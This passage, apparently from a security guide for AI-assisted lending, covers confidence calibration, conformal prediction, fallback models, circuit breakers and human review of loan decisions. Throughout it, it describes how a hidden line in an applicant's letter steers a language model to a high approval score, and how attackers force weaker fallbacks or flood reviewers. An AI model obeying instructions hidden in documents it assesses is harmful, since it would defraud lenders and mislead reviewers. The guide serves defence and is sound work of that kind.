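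*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) found that a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on lookup tasks and worst on captions and true-or-false questions. A lender should therefore check calibration separately for each field that a model extracts from a letter.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

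Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into sets of possible answers with a guaranteed hit rate, even if the model is poorly calibrated. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) describes the most common version. For a 95% guarantee, the lender could apply it like this:

1. It takes 999 past applications for which it has verified the right answer, "sound" or "unsound".
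2. For each one, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes number 950, because 95% of 999 + 1 is 950. Suppose that result is 0.88.
4. For a new application, it keeps every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.88, or 12%.

If the model assigns 93% to "sound" and 7% to "unsound", only "sound" remains and the lender can act on it. If it assigns 70% and 30%, both answers remain and the lender defers the case. The remaining answers include the right one with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model leaves both answers in more cases, so the lender defers more often.

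The 95% applies to all applications together, including the deferred ones. With only two possible answers, a set that contains both is always right, so every miss falls among the automated cases. If the lender automates half its applications, up to 10% of those automated decisions could be wrong. Rafe and Das controlled the error rate among accepted cases directly with Learn-then-Test, a method that treats the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests. To keep errors at or below 5% with 90% confidence, Jev's gate could accept only 52.8% of customer requests instead of 93%, and 8.3% of workflow decisions instead of 17%.

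Both guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. For conformal prediction, the precise condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases must not change their joint probability (*WATCH*, 2025). *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations "all too common". A lender that uses repayment as the right answer violates the condition because it has outcomes only for loans it granted. Auditing a random sample of all applications would provide better calibration cases, as long as the market doesn't change much before the lender uses them.

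Researchers have developed versions that tolerate some change. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) assumes a limit on how far the cases can shift. In tests on images, its method recovered some of the lost reliability by producing larger sets, which for a lender would mean more deferrals. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), if the shift can be of any size and kind, only a weaker guarantee is available, which is that the hit rate will hold on average over the whole stream of cases.

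### Why the gate weakens under attack

A confidence of 97% means that the model was wrong in 3% of the ordinary cases in which it reported that figure. An attacker's case isn't one of those ordinary cases, and the attacker may be able to keep changing it until the model misjudges it with high confidence.

Suppose the gate accepts 3,900 ordinary approvals in a month, of which 3%, or 117, are wrong. The 100 manipulated applications also arrive with a confidence of 97%, and all of them are wrong. The error rate among the accepted approvals rises from 3% to 5.4%. The gate calculated an expected loss of €15 for each manipulated application, but the lender loses €500 or more. A 95% guarantee over all 10,000 applications could still hold, because it allows 500 misses and the attack adds only 100.

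Raising the threshold mainly defers honest applicants. Carl's hidden line requested a score of 95, but he could just as easily have requested 99. An attacker who alters the form can keep altering it after the recommendation changes to push the score higher, although this may take more attempts. The attacker can also tell from an immediate payout that the application passed the gate, even if the lender never reveals the score. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven decision models on business tasks and found that a confidence threshold did not reliably screen out manipulated cases. The researchers' employer sells AI security.

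An intruder in the supplier's systems can attach a score of 99 to every recommendation without having to search for a suitable case. A learned deferral rule has similar weaknesses if it relies on the same score or on fields that the applicant wrote. The lender should keep the gate because it still catches many ordinary errors, but should also have grounds for deferring a case that don't depend on the model's confidence.

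### Signals to add to confidence

The threshold falls as the amount at stake rises. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost of rejection that can vary from case to case. If a wrong approval loses half the loan, the threshold is the familiar 4% for a €1,000 loan but about 0.4% for Carl's €9,500. To show with 95% confidence that errors are that rare, the lender would need roughly 700 verified cases with no errors, so it is simpler to defer every large loan.

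Applicants choose the loan amount, so an attacker can ask for less or split one large loan into several small ones. Asking for less also reduces the attacker's profit. Splitting fails if the lender uses its own records to calculate its total exposure to each applicant, unless the attacker has several identities.

The second signal is novelty, meaning how little a case resembles earlier ones. A model can be highly confident about a novel case. In the customer-request test, the threshold that kept Jev's errors near 5% also accepted 31% of the requests that belonged to none of the 150 handlers. Adding "out of scope" to the allowed answers reduced this to 19.5%. The lender can also measure novelty with a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration cases at least as unusual as the new one. If new cases resemble the calibration cases, at most 1% of them will have a p-value of 1%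 or less, so *WATCH* treats extreme values as evidence of a shift. Deferring every case with a p-value of 1% or less would send about 100 ordinary applications a month to an officer.

An attacker can avoid looking unusual by copying the figures of a typical good borrower. Hiding a line in the letter of an otherwise ordinary application doesn't make the form look any more unusual either. How unusual an application looks is a more useful signal when it is based on facts that take time or money to fake, such as years of account activity.

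The third signal is how much of the evidence the interested party wrote. The lender knows the source of each field and can score the application twice, once with everything and once with only independent records such as the account history. If the recommendation changes, it depends on the applicant's own words, and the lender defers the case. With the invented scores used earlier, Carl's application gets 95 with his letter and 42 without it. An honest applicant who explains a gap in income would also have to wait, which seems reasonable because nobody has checked the explanation yet.

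| Signal | What an applicant can do about it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Alter the case until the confidence is high | Limits on repeat applications |
| Amount at stake | Ask for less, or split the loan | Smaller profit, and total exposure in the lender's records |
| Novelty | Imitate an ordinary application | Facts from outside records with a long history |
| Evidence written by the applicant | Write less, or get an accomplice to vouch for a claim | The lender decides which sources count as independent |

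Applicants have the least control over the last signal, but they still have some. The fraud ring built a genuine repayment record by repaying dozens of small loans, and an accomplice can create a genuine account history by paying a fake salary for six months. Agreement between several models could also serve as a signal, though one manipulated letter may influence them all.

Each signal should be able to trigger a deferral on its own. If the lender averaged them, 99% confidence could outweigh the fact that the recommendation no longer holds without the letter. Alves and Vermeersch also recommend that people review a fraction of the high-confidence answers. If the lender picks these at random, an attacker can't avoid review by making an application look ordinary.

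## Falling back to rules, simpler models or a halt

A confidence gate doesn't help when the model produces no recommendation. If the supplier's service goes down on the last working day of the month, the lender will have about 500 applications and no recommendations for them. It should decide in advance how to handle them. Otherwise someone will have to improvise under pressure, and may approve all the small loans because that is the quickest way to clear the queue.

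### The fallback ladder

The lender can arrange its options as a ladder, on which each step down gives up more accuracy or speed.

| Step | When it applies | Who may invoke it | What the lender loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Everything works | Normal operation | Nothing |
| Model trained without the affected data | A data source is missing or corrupt | Software, for each application | Some accuracy |
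| Simple model or rules built into the lender's own software | The model service fails, or someone may have tampered with it | Software after repeated failures, or the engineer on duty | Much more accuracy |
| Held case | No automatic decision is safe, or the application looks manipulated | Any control, for that application | Time, for the applicant and the staff |
| Full stop | Someone may have compromised the decision module or the payment records | The security officer on duty, or software if payouts look wildly wrong | All new lending until the restart |

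After a fault, the decision module falls back to the next option that still works. If an application looks manipulated, the module should hold it immediately instead of falling back, because a simpler model is probably easier to deceive.

*Mission-Critical AI* (Sardana, 2026) describes a similar range of operating modes, from full automation to controlled degradation, but gives no measurements. The payment company Trustly has published some measurements.

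### How Trustly's risk models fall back

Trustly uses data from customers' banks to assess the fraud risk of millions of payments a month. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant et al., 2025) describes the company's architecture, which has three fallback steps to handle missing data, corrupt data, an unavailable model or a model that responds too slowly.

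1. If a group of features is missing, the software switches to a model that Trustly trained without that group. Trustly can measure this model's accuracy in advance, whereas it is hard to predict how the main model would perform with gaps in its data.
2. If the model doesn't respond, the software may call it again or use another available model. The choice depends on the transaction, the likelihood of another failure and the extra time.
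3. If no other model is available, a small model built into the main application assesses the payment from fewer features.

Retries have to fit within the time that the customer's software will wait. Polleti and colleagues give the example of a 300-millisecond limit. Waiting 100 milliseconds for each answer would allow one call and two retries but leave no time for a fallback. Calling the fallback models in parallel with the main one avoids this, because their scores are ready if the main model fails. Doing so for every payment wastes computing power, so Polleti and colleagues suggest reserving it for cases such as large payments, where an error would cost most.

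The paper compares the models by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises how well a model catches frauds without raising false alarms. The largest gap between the main model and an ordinary fallback model was 9.09%, and the gap for the built-in model was 58.06%. The paper doesn't specify whether these are relative differences or percentage points. If they are relative and the main model scored 0.60, the fallback model would score about 0.55 and the built-in one about 0.25. Fewer than one in ten million of Trustly's payments (0.00001%) reach the built-in model. At that rate, a lender with 10,000 applications a month would take more than 80 years to see one such case.

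The number of possible fallback models grows quickly with the number of feature groups. Polleti and colleagues put the maximum at N! for N groups, but the correct maximum is 2ᴺ − 2. Each group is either present or missing, which gives 2ᴺ combinations, and two of these are excluded because one is the main model with all the groups and the other has no data. Both formulas give 6 for the paper's example of three groups, but for four groups the correct number is 14, not 24. Few companies would want to maintain even 14 models. A company can cover every partial failure with N models, each using a single group, and Trustly keeps only a small set that performs well.

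A fallback model can perform well on ordinary cases and still be a poor choice for security. If the lender's connection to an applicant's bank fails, only the form and the letter remain, and the applicant wrote both. A model trained on those two might lose little accuracy on honest applicants while accepting almost any invented income. The lender should therefore not pay automatically based on that model, even if its PR-AUC is high.

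### Circuit breakers

Retrying helps with brief failures but can prolong others. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022) points out that overload often triggers retries, which tend to make it worse. If every call fails and the lender's software always tries three times, the service receives three times its normal traffic. *Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of recovery methods, recommends limiting the number of retries and avoiding them for operations that are unsafe to repeat. The lender's software can safely request a score twice, but repeating a payment instruction may pay out the loan twice.

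A circuit breaker temporarily stops calls to a failing service. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes it as a state machine with three states. The states' names come from electrical circuits, so "closed" means requests get through.

| State | Where a new application goes | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | To the main model | Too many failures within a set period open the breaker |
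| Open | Straight to the fallback | When a timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A few go to the main model as a test, the rest to the fallback | Enough successes in a row close the breaker, and a single failure opens it again |

The thresholds have to suit the traffic. By default, Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, a component for Java programs, opens when at least half of the last 100 calls have failed. It stays open for 60 seconds and then allows ten test calls. If the lender's 500 daily applications arrive evenly over eight hours, the 50 failures needed to open the breaker would take about 48 minutes to accumulate. The lender might instead set it to open after five failures in the last ten calls, which would take about five minutes. By default, the breaker also counts a call as slow only if it takes more than a minute.

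Like Trustly, the lender depends on many banks for its data. Microsoft warns against using one circuit breaker for several independent providers, because a fault at one can then block access to the others. The lender should therefore give each bank connection its own breaker.

A circuit breaker counts errors and delays. If a compromised model promptly returns a recommendation to approve everyone, it causes neither, and the breaker stays closed. The breaker must therefore also be able to open on other evidence, such as an alarm from the cumulative-sum test. Resilience4j has a forced-open state that lasts until someone ends it, and *Circuit breaker pattern*, from Amazon's cloud-computing division AWS, advises letting administrators open or close a circuit manually.

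### Fallbacks that fail when needed

Amazon's engineers almost never use fallbacks in their own systems. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues that a rarely used path is hard to test and that its faults tend to go unnoticed for months or years. It describes an outage from around 2001, when each web server took the delivery times shown on Amazon's website from a local cache of recent database results. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The sudden load locked up the database, which took down the whole website and halted Amazon's warehouses worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no delivery times.

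AWS's remedy is to run both paths all the time and use answers from both. The lender could run its simple rules on every application and let them decide a random 1% of small loans. It would quickly notice if the rules stopped working and would learn how many of the loans they approve go bad, but it would make somewhat worse decisions on that 1%. Another AWS alternative is to report the error and let the caller try again later, which for a lender means asking the applicant to come back tomorrow.

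### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have traditionally been more optimistic about backup systems. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, which was designed to let engineers upgrade control software without stopping the plant. A complex controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the machine. A monitor watches the machine's state and hands control to a simple, trusted controller before the state becomes dangerous.

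*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slower one has been proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete anything. It then runs a quick check that the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

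Often nobody can check a controller's command directly, so Simplex checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, and rejects it if not. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older Boeing 747, can handle. The same approach suits neural networks, which Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) treat as untrustworthy by definition in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They ran the network and the safety functions in isolated parts of one computer, and tested the arrangement on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. In these tests, the backup helped prevent faults caused by the network.

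A loan recommendation is like a command that nobody can check at once, since the lender needs months to find out whether the borrower repays. But while a trusted controller can steady a tilting pendulum, no set of rules can retrieve money from a fraudster who has disappeared. For the lender, a recoverable state is one in which the money has not yet left or the lender can afford to lose it. The hard limits and the daily cap serve as the monitor by keeping the total at risk within what the lender can afford to lose.

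Sha sets three conditions for the simple component. Faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one, which must also run in time and work correctly despite all the faults the design is meant to withstand. Fallback rules that use a field extracted by the lender's LLM violate the first condition, because a hidden line in the letter can affect them through that field. A fallback model trained on the same poisoned data as the main one would have a similar weakness.

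*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. The lender should also apply its hard limits to the fallback's recommendations.

### Failing closed and failing open

A car can fall back on standing still, which is fairly safe. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) note in *Trustworthy AI* that this has become an indispensable failsafe in driver-assistance products. Business decisions have no equivalent safe state, because stopping them also harms someone. The table compares the two choices for four controls: a loan assessment, an invoice check, a check that holds suspicious card payments, and a spam filter for complaints.

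| Action | Who suffers if the control fails closed | Who suffers if it fails open | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | An applicant who needs a car repaired to get to work | The lender, and borrowers who can't repay | Hold, except for small loans to known customers |
| Supplier payment | A supplier who needs the money for wages | The company, if the invoice is forged | Pay known suppliers at unchanged accounts, up to their usual amounts |
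| Card payment | A customer who can't pay for groceries | The cardholder or the bank, if the card is stolen | Let small payments through and hold the rest |
| Complaint | A customer whose complaint reaches nobody | Staff who have to read spam | Let everything through |

Software can also fail in a way that nobody chose. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, failed to deliver much of it for about two hours and ten minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file used by its bot detection system. Newer parts of the network returned errors to visitors. ilert's *Postmortem Library* recounts that older parts kept running but replaced the missing bot score with zero, which looked valid, so websites with rules based on the score blocked legitimate traffic. If the lender's software replaced a missing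 score with 0, it could refuse everyone, and if the default were "approve", it could pay everyone. The software should leave a missing score missing, so that the decision module's format check catches it.

According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), the company's systems now keep the last working configuration if they can't read a new one. If that isn't available either, each system fails open or closed depending on which does less harm, and the bot detector fails open. The lender could similarly keep last month's model ready, but it should not return to that model if it installed the new one to stop a known attack.

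The best choice also depends on why the control failed. Suppose 0.2% of €100 card payments are fraudulent and the bank bears the loss. Letting a payment through unchecked costs 20 cents on average, probably less than refusing an honest customer would. But if thieves know that the check is off and make 20% of the payments, the average cost rises to €20.

### Forced fallback

An attacker who can't deceive the main model may be able to force a fallback, causing an outage or an alarm to reach a weaker step of the ladder. The attacker could flood the model service, but an applicant may need no technical skill. Polleti and colleagues mention that some banks are less reliable data providers than others. An applicant could open an account at a bank whose connection often fails, then apply during a failure to be assessed by the model that doesn't use account history.

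Figures from accidental failures therefore understate how much fraud the fallback will face. Suppose outages send 0.1% of the lender's applications to its simple rules. If manipulated applications arrived at random times, only one in a thousand would go to the rules, or about one every ten months. An attacker who causes an outage and then submits 100 applications sends all 100 to the rules. Trustly's figure of less than 0.00001% has the same limitation. Polleti and colleagues cite fraudsters who benefit from outages as a reason for having fallbacks, but they report no test in which someone deliberately causes the failures.

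A control that reacts quickly is also easier to trigger on purpose. If five failures in ten calls open the breaker, an attacker may only need to send five letters long enough to make the model time out. The lender can reject such letters before they reach the model and exclude errors caused by the loan application from the count, which Resilience4j allows. Similarly, if three detector alarms in an hour switched every application to the rules, an attacker could first send three obvious forgeries to force the switch. An alarm about one letter should put only that application on hold, and the lender should replace the model only if there is evidence of a problem with the model.

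Someone who wants to damage the lender has the opposite aim and would welcome a complete halt. The lender may not know for hours which kind of attacker it faces, or whether it faces one at all. Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* reported that Cloudflare's staff at first mistook the November fault for a deliberate flood of traffic. It is therefore safer to apply the same restrictions in every fallback, even if the cause looks innocent.

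### Lower limits, delayed payment and rechecks

Lower limits reduce what an attacker can gain from a weaker fallback. Suppose an attacker forces the fallback and submits 100 applications for €9,500 each, and the rules approve them all. With the normal limits, the lender could pay out €950,000 that day. If the maximum loan in fallback mode is €1,500, the attacker gets at most €150,000, and a daily cap of €60,000 reduces this further. But the cap allows only 40 loans of that size a day, compared with the usual 195 or so. Most honest applicants would have to wait, and an attacker who applied early could use up the whole amount.

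Delaying payment gives the lender time to restore the main model. During an outage, the lender could tell applicants that their approval is provisional and pay them two working days later. Microsoft suggests that a circuit breaker can record requests in a journal and replay them once the service is back. The lender would run the recorded applications through the main model before paying, and send a loan officer any application where the model disagrees with the provisional approval. If the outage outlasts the delay, the payments should stay on hold. Otherwise, an attacker could get provisional approvals paid without this check just by keeping the service down until the delay ends.

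Rechecking catches only what the main model would have caught. A hidden line in an application that deceives the model in normal operation will also deceive it during the recheck, so the lender should compare the application with outside records too. If the lender has already paid out the money, the recheck can still show which loans to investigate and whether the same group applied for several of them.

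### Returning to the main model

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the simple controller in the original Simplex design stays in charge permanently once it takes over, and they add a way to switch back. Switching back too readily can lead to repeated alternation between the two controllers, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make a system unstable. One solution they mention is hysteresis, which means requiring stronger evidence to return to the main controller than to leave it. The lender might leave the main model after five failures in ten calls but return only after 50 successes in a row.

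Even then, traffic should return gradually. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes restoring a recovered tool to full use over several successful calls, so a sudden rush does not overwhelm it. The lender could send 10% of new applications to the main model for an hour, then half, then all of them, and add the held applications at a similar pace.

After a suspected attack, the circuit breaker should not close automatically after a set time and put the model back in use. Test calls can succeed even if an attacker has replaced the model. Staff should first check that the model file's hash matches the stored one or, if the lender rents the model, rerun old applications and compare the results with the originals. One person on duty should be able to stop automatic payouts, but restarting them should require two people.

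Those people also need access that doesn't depend on the systems that have failed. Cloudflare's engineers rely on the company's own products for access, so a network-wide outage could lock them out of the tools they need for repairs. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026. A lender could run a smaller drill by switching off the main model for an hour on a quiet morning, with the lower limits in force.

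## Handing the decision to a person

Held applications, deferred recommendations and some outages leave the decision to a loan officer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) point out in *Position* that an attack on a model that advises people is only half successful when the model gives the wrong answer, because someone still has to act on it. A loan officer can therefore stop a manipulated application that got past every other control, but only if the trick that deceived the model does not also deceive the officer.

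### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the lender refers Carl's application to an officer. Her screen shows the score of 95, a paragraph in which the model praises his finances, and his letter. She seems to have three pieces of evidence, but all three depend on what Carl wrote, and the white line in the letter is invisible to her. To be an independent control, she needs:

- **Original evidence.** She should see the file that Carl sent next to the text that the software extracted from it, so that the hidden line stands out. A summary by the model may repeat whatever the line told it to write.
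- **A source the applicant did not write.** She can use the same outside checks as in a random audit, but should take the employer's number from a public register instead of the form.
- **Time.** Checking these sources takes longer than reading a summary, and people under tight deadlines tend to follow the AI, according to the research that *Position* reviews.
- **Authority to refuse.** She must be able to turn down a loan that the model recommends without asking a sales manager, and her bonus should not depend on the number of approvals.
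- **A record of outcomes.** She should learn which of her past decisions were wrong. Random audits can tell her sooner than defaults.

### Misleading explanations

The model's written explanation is a particular risk because it can make a wrong recommendation look well founded. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested this on 205 people recruited from a US university and from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant saw 40 exam questions from various fields, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, in random order. A language model wrote the explanations, with instructions that varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and the researchers filtered out the least convincing ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

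Participants gave the explanation as their reason in about 65% of cases. In these cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. This comparison probably overstates the problem, because participants who noticed a flawed explanation may have given their own knowledge as the reason instead. Across all ratings, wrong answers scored about 0.37 points lower than right ones. Participants who relied on their own knowledge distinguished them much better, with average ratings of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

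The effect varied widely with the subject and the difficulty of the question.

| Questions | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Easy questions, all subjects | 3.69 | 4.98 |

On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers 0.2 points more than right ones. The most persuasive explanations cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone, while flattery and emotional appeals were generally less persuasive. An attacker who can influence what a lender's model writes would therefore try to make it read like an ordinary credit report.

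The experiment measured trust, not decisions, and its participants were not professionals and had no case file to check. The experiment also had no condition without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations added. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) included such a condition. People followed an AI's predictions more often when these came with a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation, but their decisions were not measurably more accurate.

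A lender should therefore be careful about choosing explanations that its staff find trustworthy. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), underwriters preferred the explanations of a tuned mortgage-approval model to those of an untuned one, partly because they trusted them more. That preference doesn't show whether underwriters would notice a wrong recommendation. The fraud analysts interviewed for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) wanted explanations they could easily verify against other data, which are more useful for security.

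### Automation bias in hiring and lending

Even without a persuasive explanation, people may rely too much on an automated recommendation and discount information that contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) measured how recommendations influenced hiring decisions. In the study, 528 online participants each chose three of five candidates to interview, with four minutes to read all the résumés. Two white and two non-white candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

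| AI recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Probability that participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants followed its bias almost exactly. Even some who called its recommendations poor shifted towards them. But the four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. The experiment therefore shows that a recommendation can settle a close decision, but not that a loan officer would approve an application with obvious problems.

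In a larger experiment on lending and hiring, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and found them as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. That could mean they followed both or ignored both. An earlier account of the study by EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission group, reported that they largely ignored the advice. A loan officer who ignores the model still makes her own mistakes, but an attacker gains nothing by manipulating the recommendation she receives.

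Experience seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Of the seven studies in which experts did something close to their real work, three found much weaker bias and four found none. The hiring experiment may therefore overstate how readily an experienced loan officer would follow a model.

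AI assistance can also improve review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue when a defendant doesn't respond. With an assistant that supplied citations, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. Citations let a reviewer check the source directly. These results don't establish whether the gain would hold for documents written to deceive the assistant.

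### How an attacker can flood the reviewers

If a proper review takes 15 minutes, an officer with 120 hours a month for reviews can handle 480 cases. Two officers can handle 960, so they can easily review 500 referrals a month. If an attacker raises the number to 1,500, the backlog grows by 540 cases a month. To keep up, the officers would have to cut each review to 9.6 minutes, or the lender would need four officers.

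The lender's rules send every application with an unconfirmed identity to an officer, so an attacker could easily flood the queue by submitting 1,000 forms with invented names. The lender can prevent this by making applicants complete the identity check before their application enters the queue. Each additional referral would then require a real or stolen identity.

Officers can also review related applications together. Suppose the 1,000 extra applications fall into 20 groups, each sharing a device or telephone number, and each group takes half an hour to review. Reviewing all of them would then take 10 hours instead of 250.

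The best figures on overloaded reviewers come from *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), which simulates Brazil's instant-payment system, Pix. A bank may hold a suspicious Pix payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, if no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through and the bank can't reverse it. The table compares two rules for choosing which payments analysts see. One uses fixed thresholds and blocks the highest-scoring payments outright, while the other sends analysts fewer payments as the queue grows.

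| Staffing | Alerts that expired unreviewed, fixed rule | Alerts that expired unreviewed, queue-aware rule | Victims' money stopped before payment, fixed rule | Victims' money stopped before payment, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six analysts, shifts matched to demand | 2% | 1% | 57% | 52% |
| Same hours, spread evenly over the day | 52% | 3% | 36% | 45% |
| Three analysts, shifts matched to demand | 77% | 12% | 24% | 40% |

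Matching shifts to demand made a large difference without adding hours. When fraud rose to five times its normal level and the team stayed the same size, no rule stopped more than 16% of the money before payment. Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume values for analysts' speed and accuracy, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The queue-aware rule works well in the simulation, but the simulated fraudsters don't lengthen the queue on purpose. If a lender used such a rule, an attacker could flood the queue until the rule stopped referring applications like his. The lender can hold loans for longer than half an hour, so it has less need to let applications through unread.

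### Priority rules and timeouts

The right order for reviews depends on what happens to a case while it waits. If a payment will soon go through by default, analysts should start where a minute of work prevents the largest expected loss:

priority = probability of fraud × amount / review time

If both take equally long to review, a €5,000 payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent comes before a €300 payment with a 50% chance in the review queue, because its expected loss is €500 and the smaller payment's is €150.

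Holding a loan application costs the lender little, but the delay can harm an honest applicant. Officers should therefore start with applications that a short check will probably clear, such as those with a misspelt employer name. The lender can raise a case's priority as it ages so that more complicated honest cases don't wait indefinitely. An attacker who knows the order can submit applications that look quick to clear, so the lender might also reserve a fifth of review time for cases picked at random from the queue.

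If a lender tries to shorten a long queue by approving any application that nobody has reviewed within five working days, an attacker whose application would fail a review could get it approved by making the queue long enough. In a month of 20 working days, 1,500 referrals are 75 a day, and two officers can review 48. The backlog grows by 27 a day, so after about nine days a new case has to wait five days. From then on, roughly 27 of every 75 referrals (36%) would be approved without review.

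Automatically refusing loans after a timeout would protect the money, but a saboteur could then get honest applicants refused by flooding the queue. It is better to keep the loans on hold, tell applicants about the delay and bring in trained staff from other departments.

### Four ways to organise a review

An officer can judge the application before she sees the recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known remedies for automation bias. The hiring experiment gives it some support, since participants favoured neither group when they had no recommendation. In a loan experiment in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), participants playing loan officers rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the model's prediction and could revise their decision. A lender that stores both judgements can find out how often the recommendation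 changes an officer's mind, and whether the change is usually for the better. However, the model can't save her time on the first judgement.

A person who sees the AI's recommendation first can work faster, as in the default-judgment experiment, but is more exposed to its errors. The format of the advice can reduce this exposure. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people reporting illegal online content and compared conventional AI advice with "Evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against possible answers. AI errors reduced accuracy less with the evaluative format. When the AI was right, accuracy did not differ reliably between the two formats (82.0% with evaluative, 86.7% with conventional), but the evaluative format took longer.

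Disagreeing with the model should also take no more effort than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. If an officer must justify refusing a loan in writing but can approve one with a click, the lender is encouraging her to follow the model when it recommends approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a written reason in both cases.

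Two officers can judge each application separately. If each misses 20% of manipulated applications and their errors are independent, both miss 4%. But they may miss the same ones if they read the same misleading explanation first. The second officer should also not see the first one's verdict, because she may trust a colleague even more than a model. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. None of these experiments compared one reviewer with two, so the argument for a second officer rests mainly on the calculation. Having both officers read every application would cut their capacity to 480 cases a month, below the normal 500 referrals, so the lender should reserve this design for its largest loans.

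The lender can also mix planted test cases with real applications. In the hiring experiment, the unqualified candidate served as a test case. The AI never recommended him, yet participants chose him in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%). This is good evidence that planted cases reveal inattention, but the experiment did not test whether they make reviewers more careful.

### Last line of defence or formality

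Supporters of human review see it as a necessary last control. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Human review can also improve security by catching attacks that nobody anticipated when writing the fixed rules. An officer can phone an employer, ask an applicant an unexpected question, or notice that letters from six different towns contain the same odd phrase.

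The opposing view is that review is often a formality that shifts blame. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the lending and hiring experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. A loan officer might have three minutes per case and need a manager's permission to refuse a loan. If the borrower defaults, she is on record as having approved the loan, although she had little chance to decide otherwise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for meaningful control: the system must respond to a person's reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. Neither condition holds in the officer's case, although her signature makes her look responsible.

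Either view can be right about a particular company, and the override rate alone won't settle which. A better measure is how much more often officers refuse when the model is wrong:

D = P(refuse | wrong "approve") − P(refuse | correct "approve")

Suppose 3% of the "approve" recommendations that reach officers are wrong. At one lender, officers refuse 6% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, so D is one percentage point. At another, they refuse 65% and 5%, so D is 60 points. The overall refusal rates look similar, at 5.0% and 6.8%, but only the second lender has a working control.

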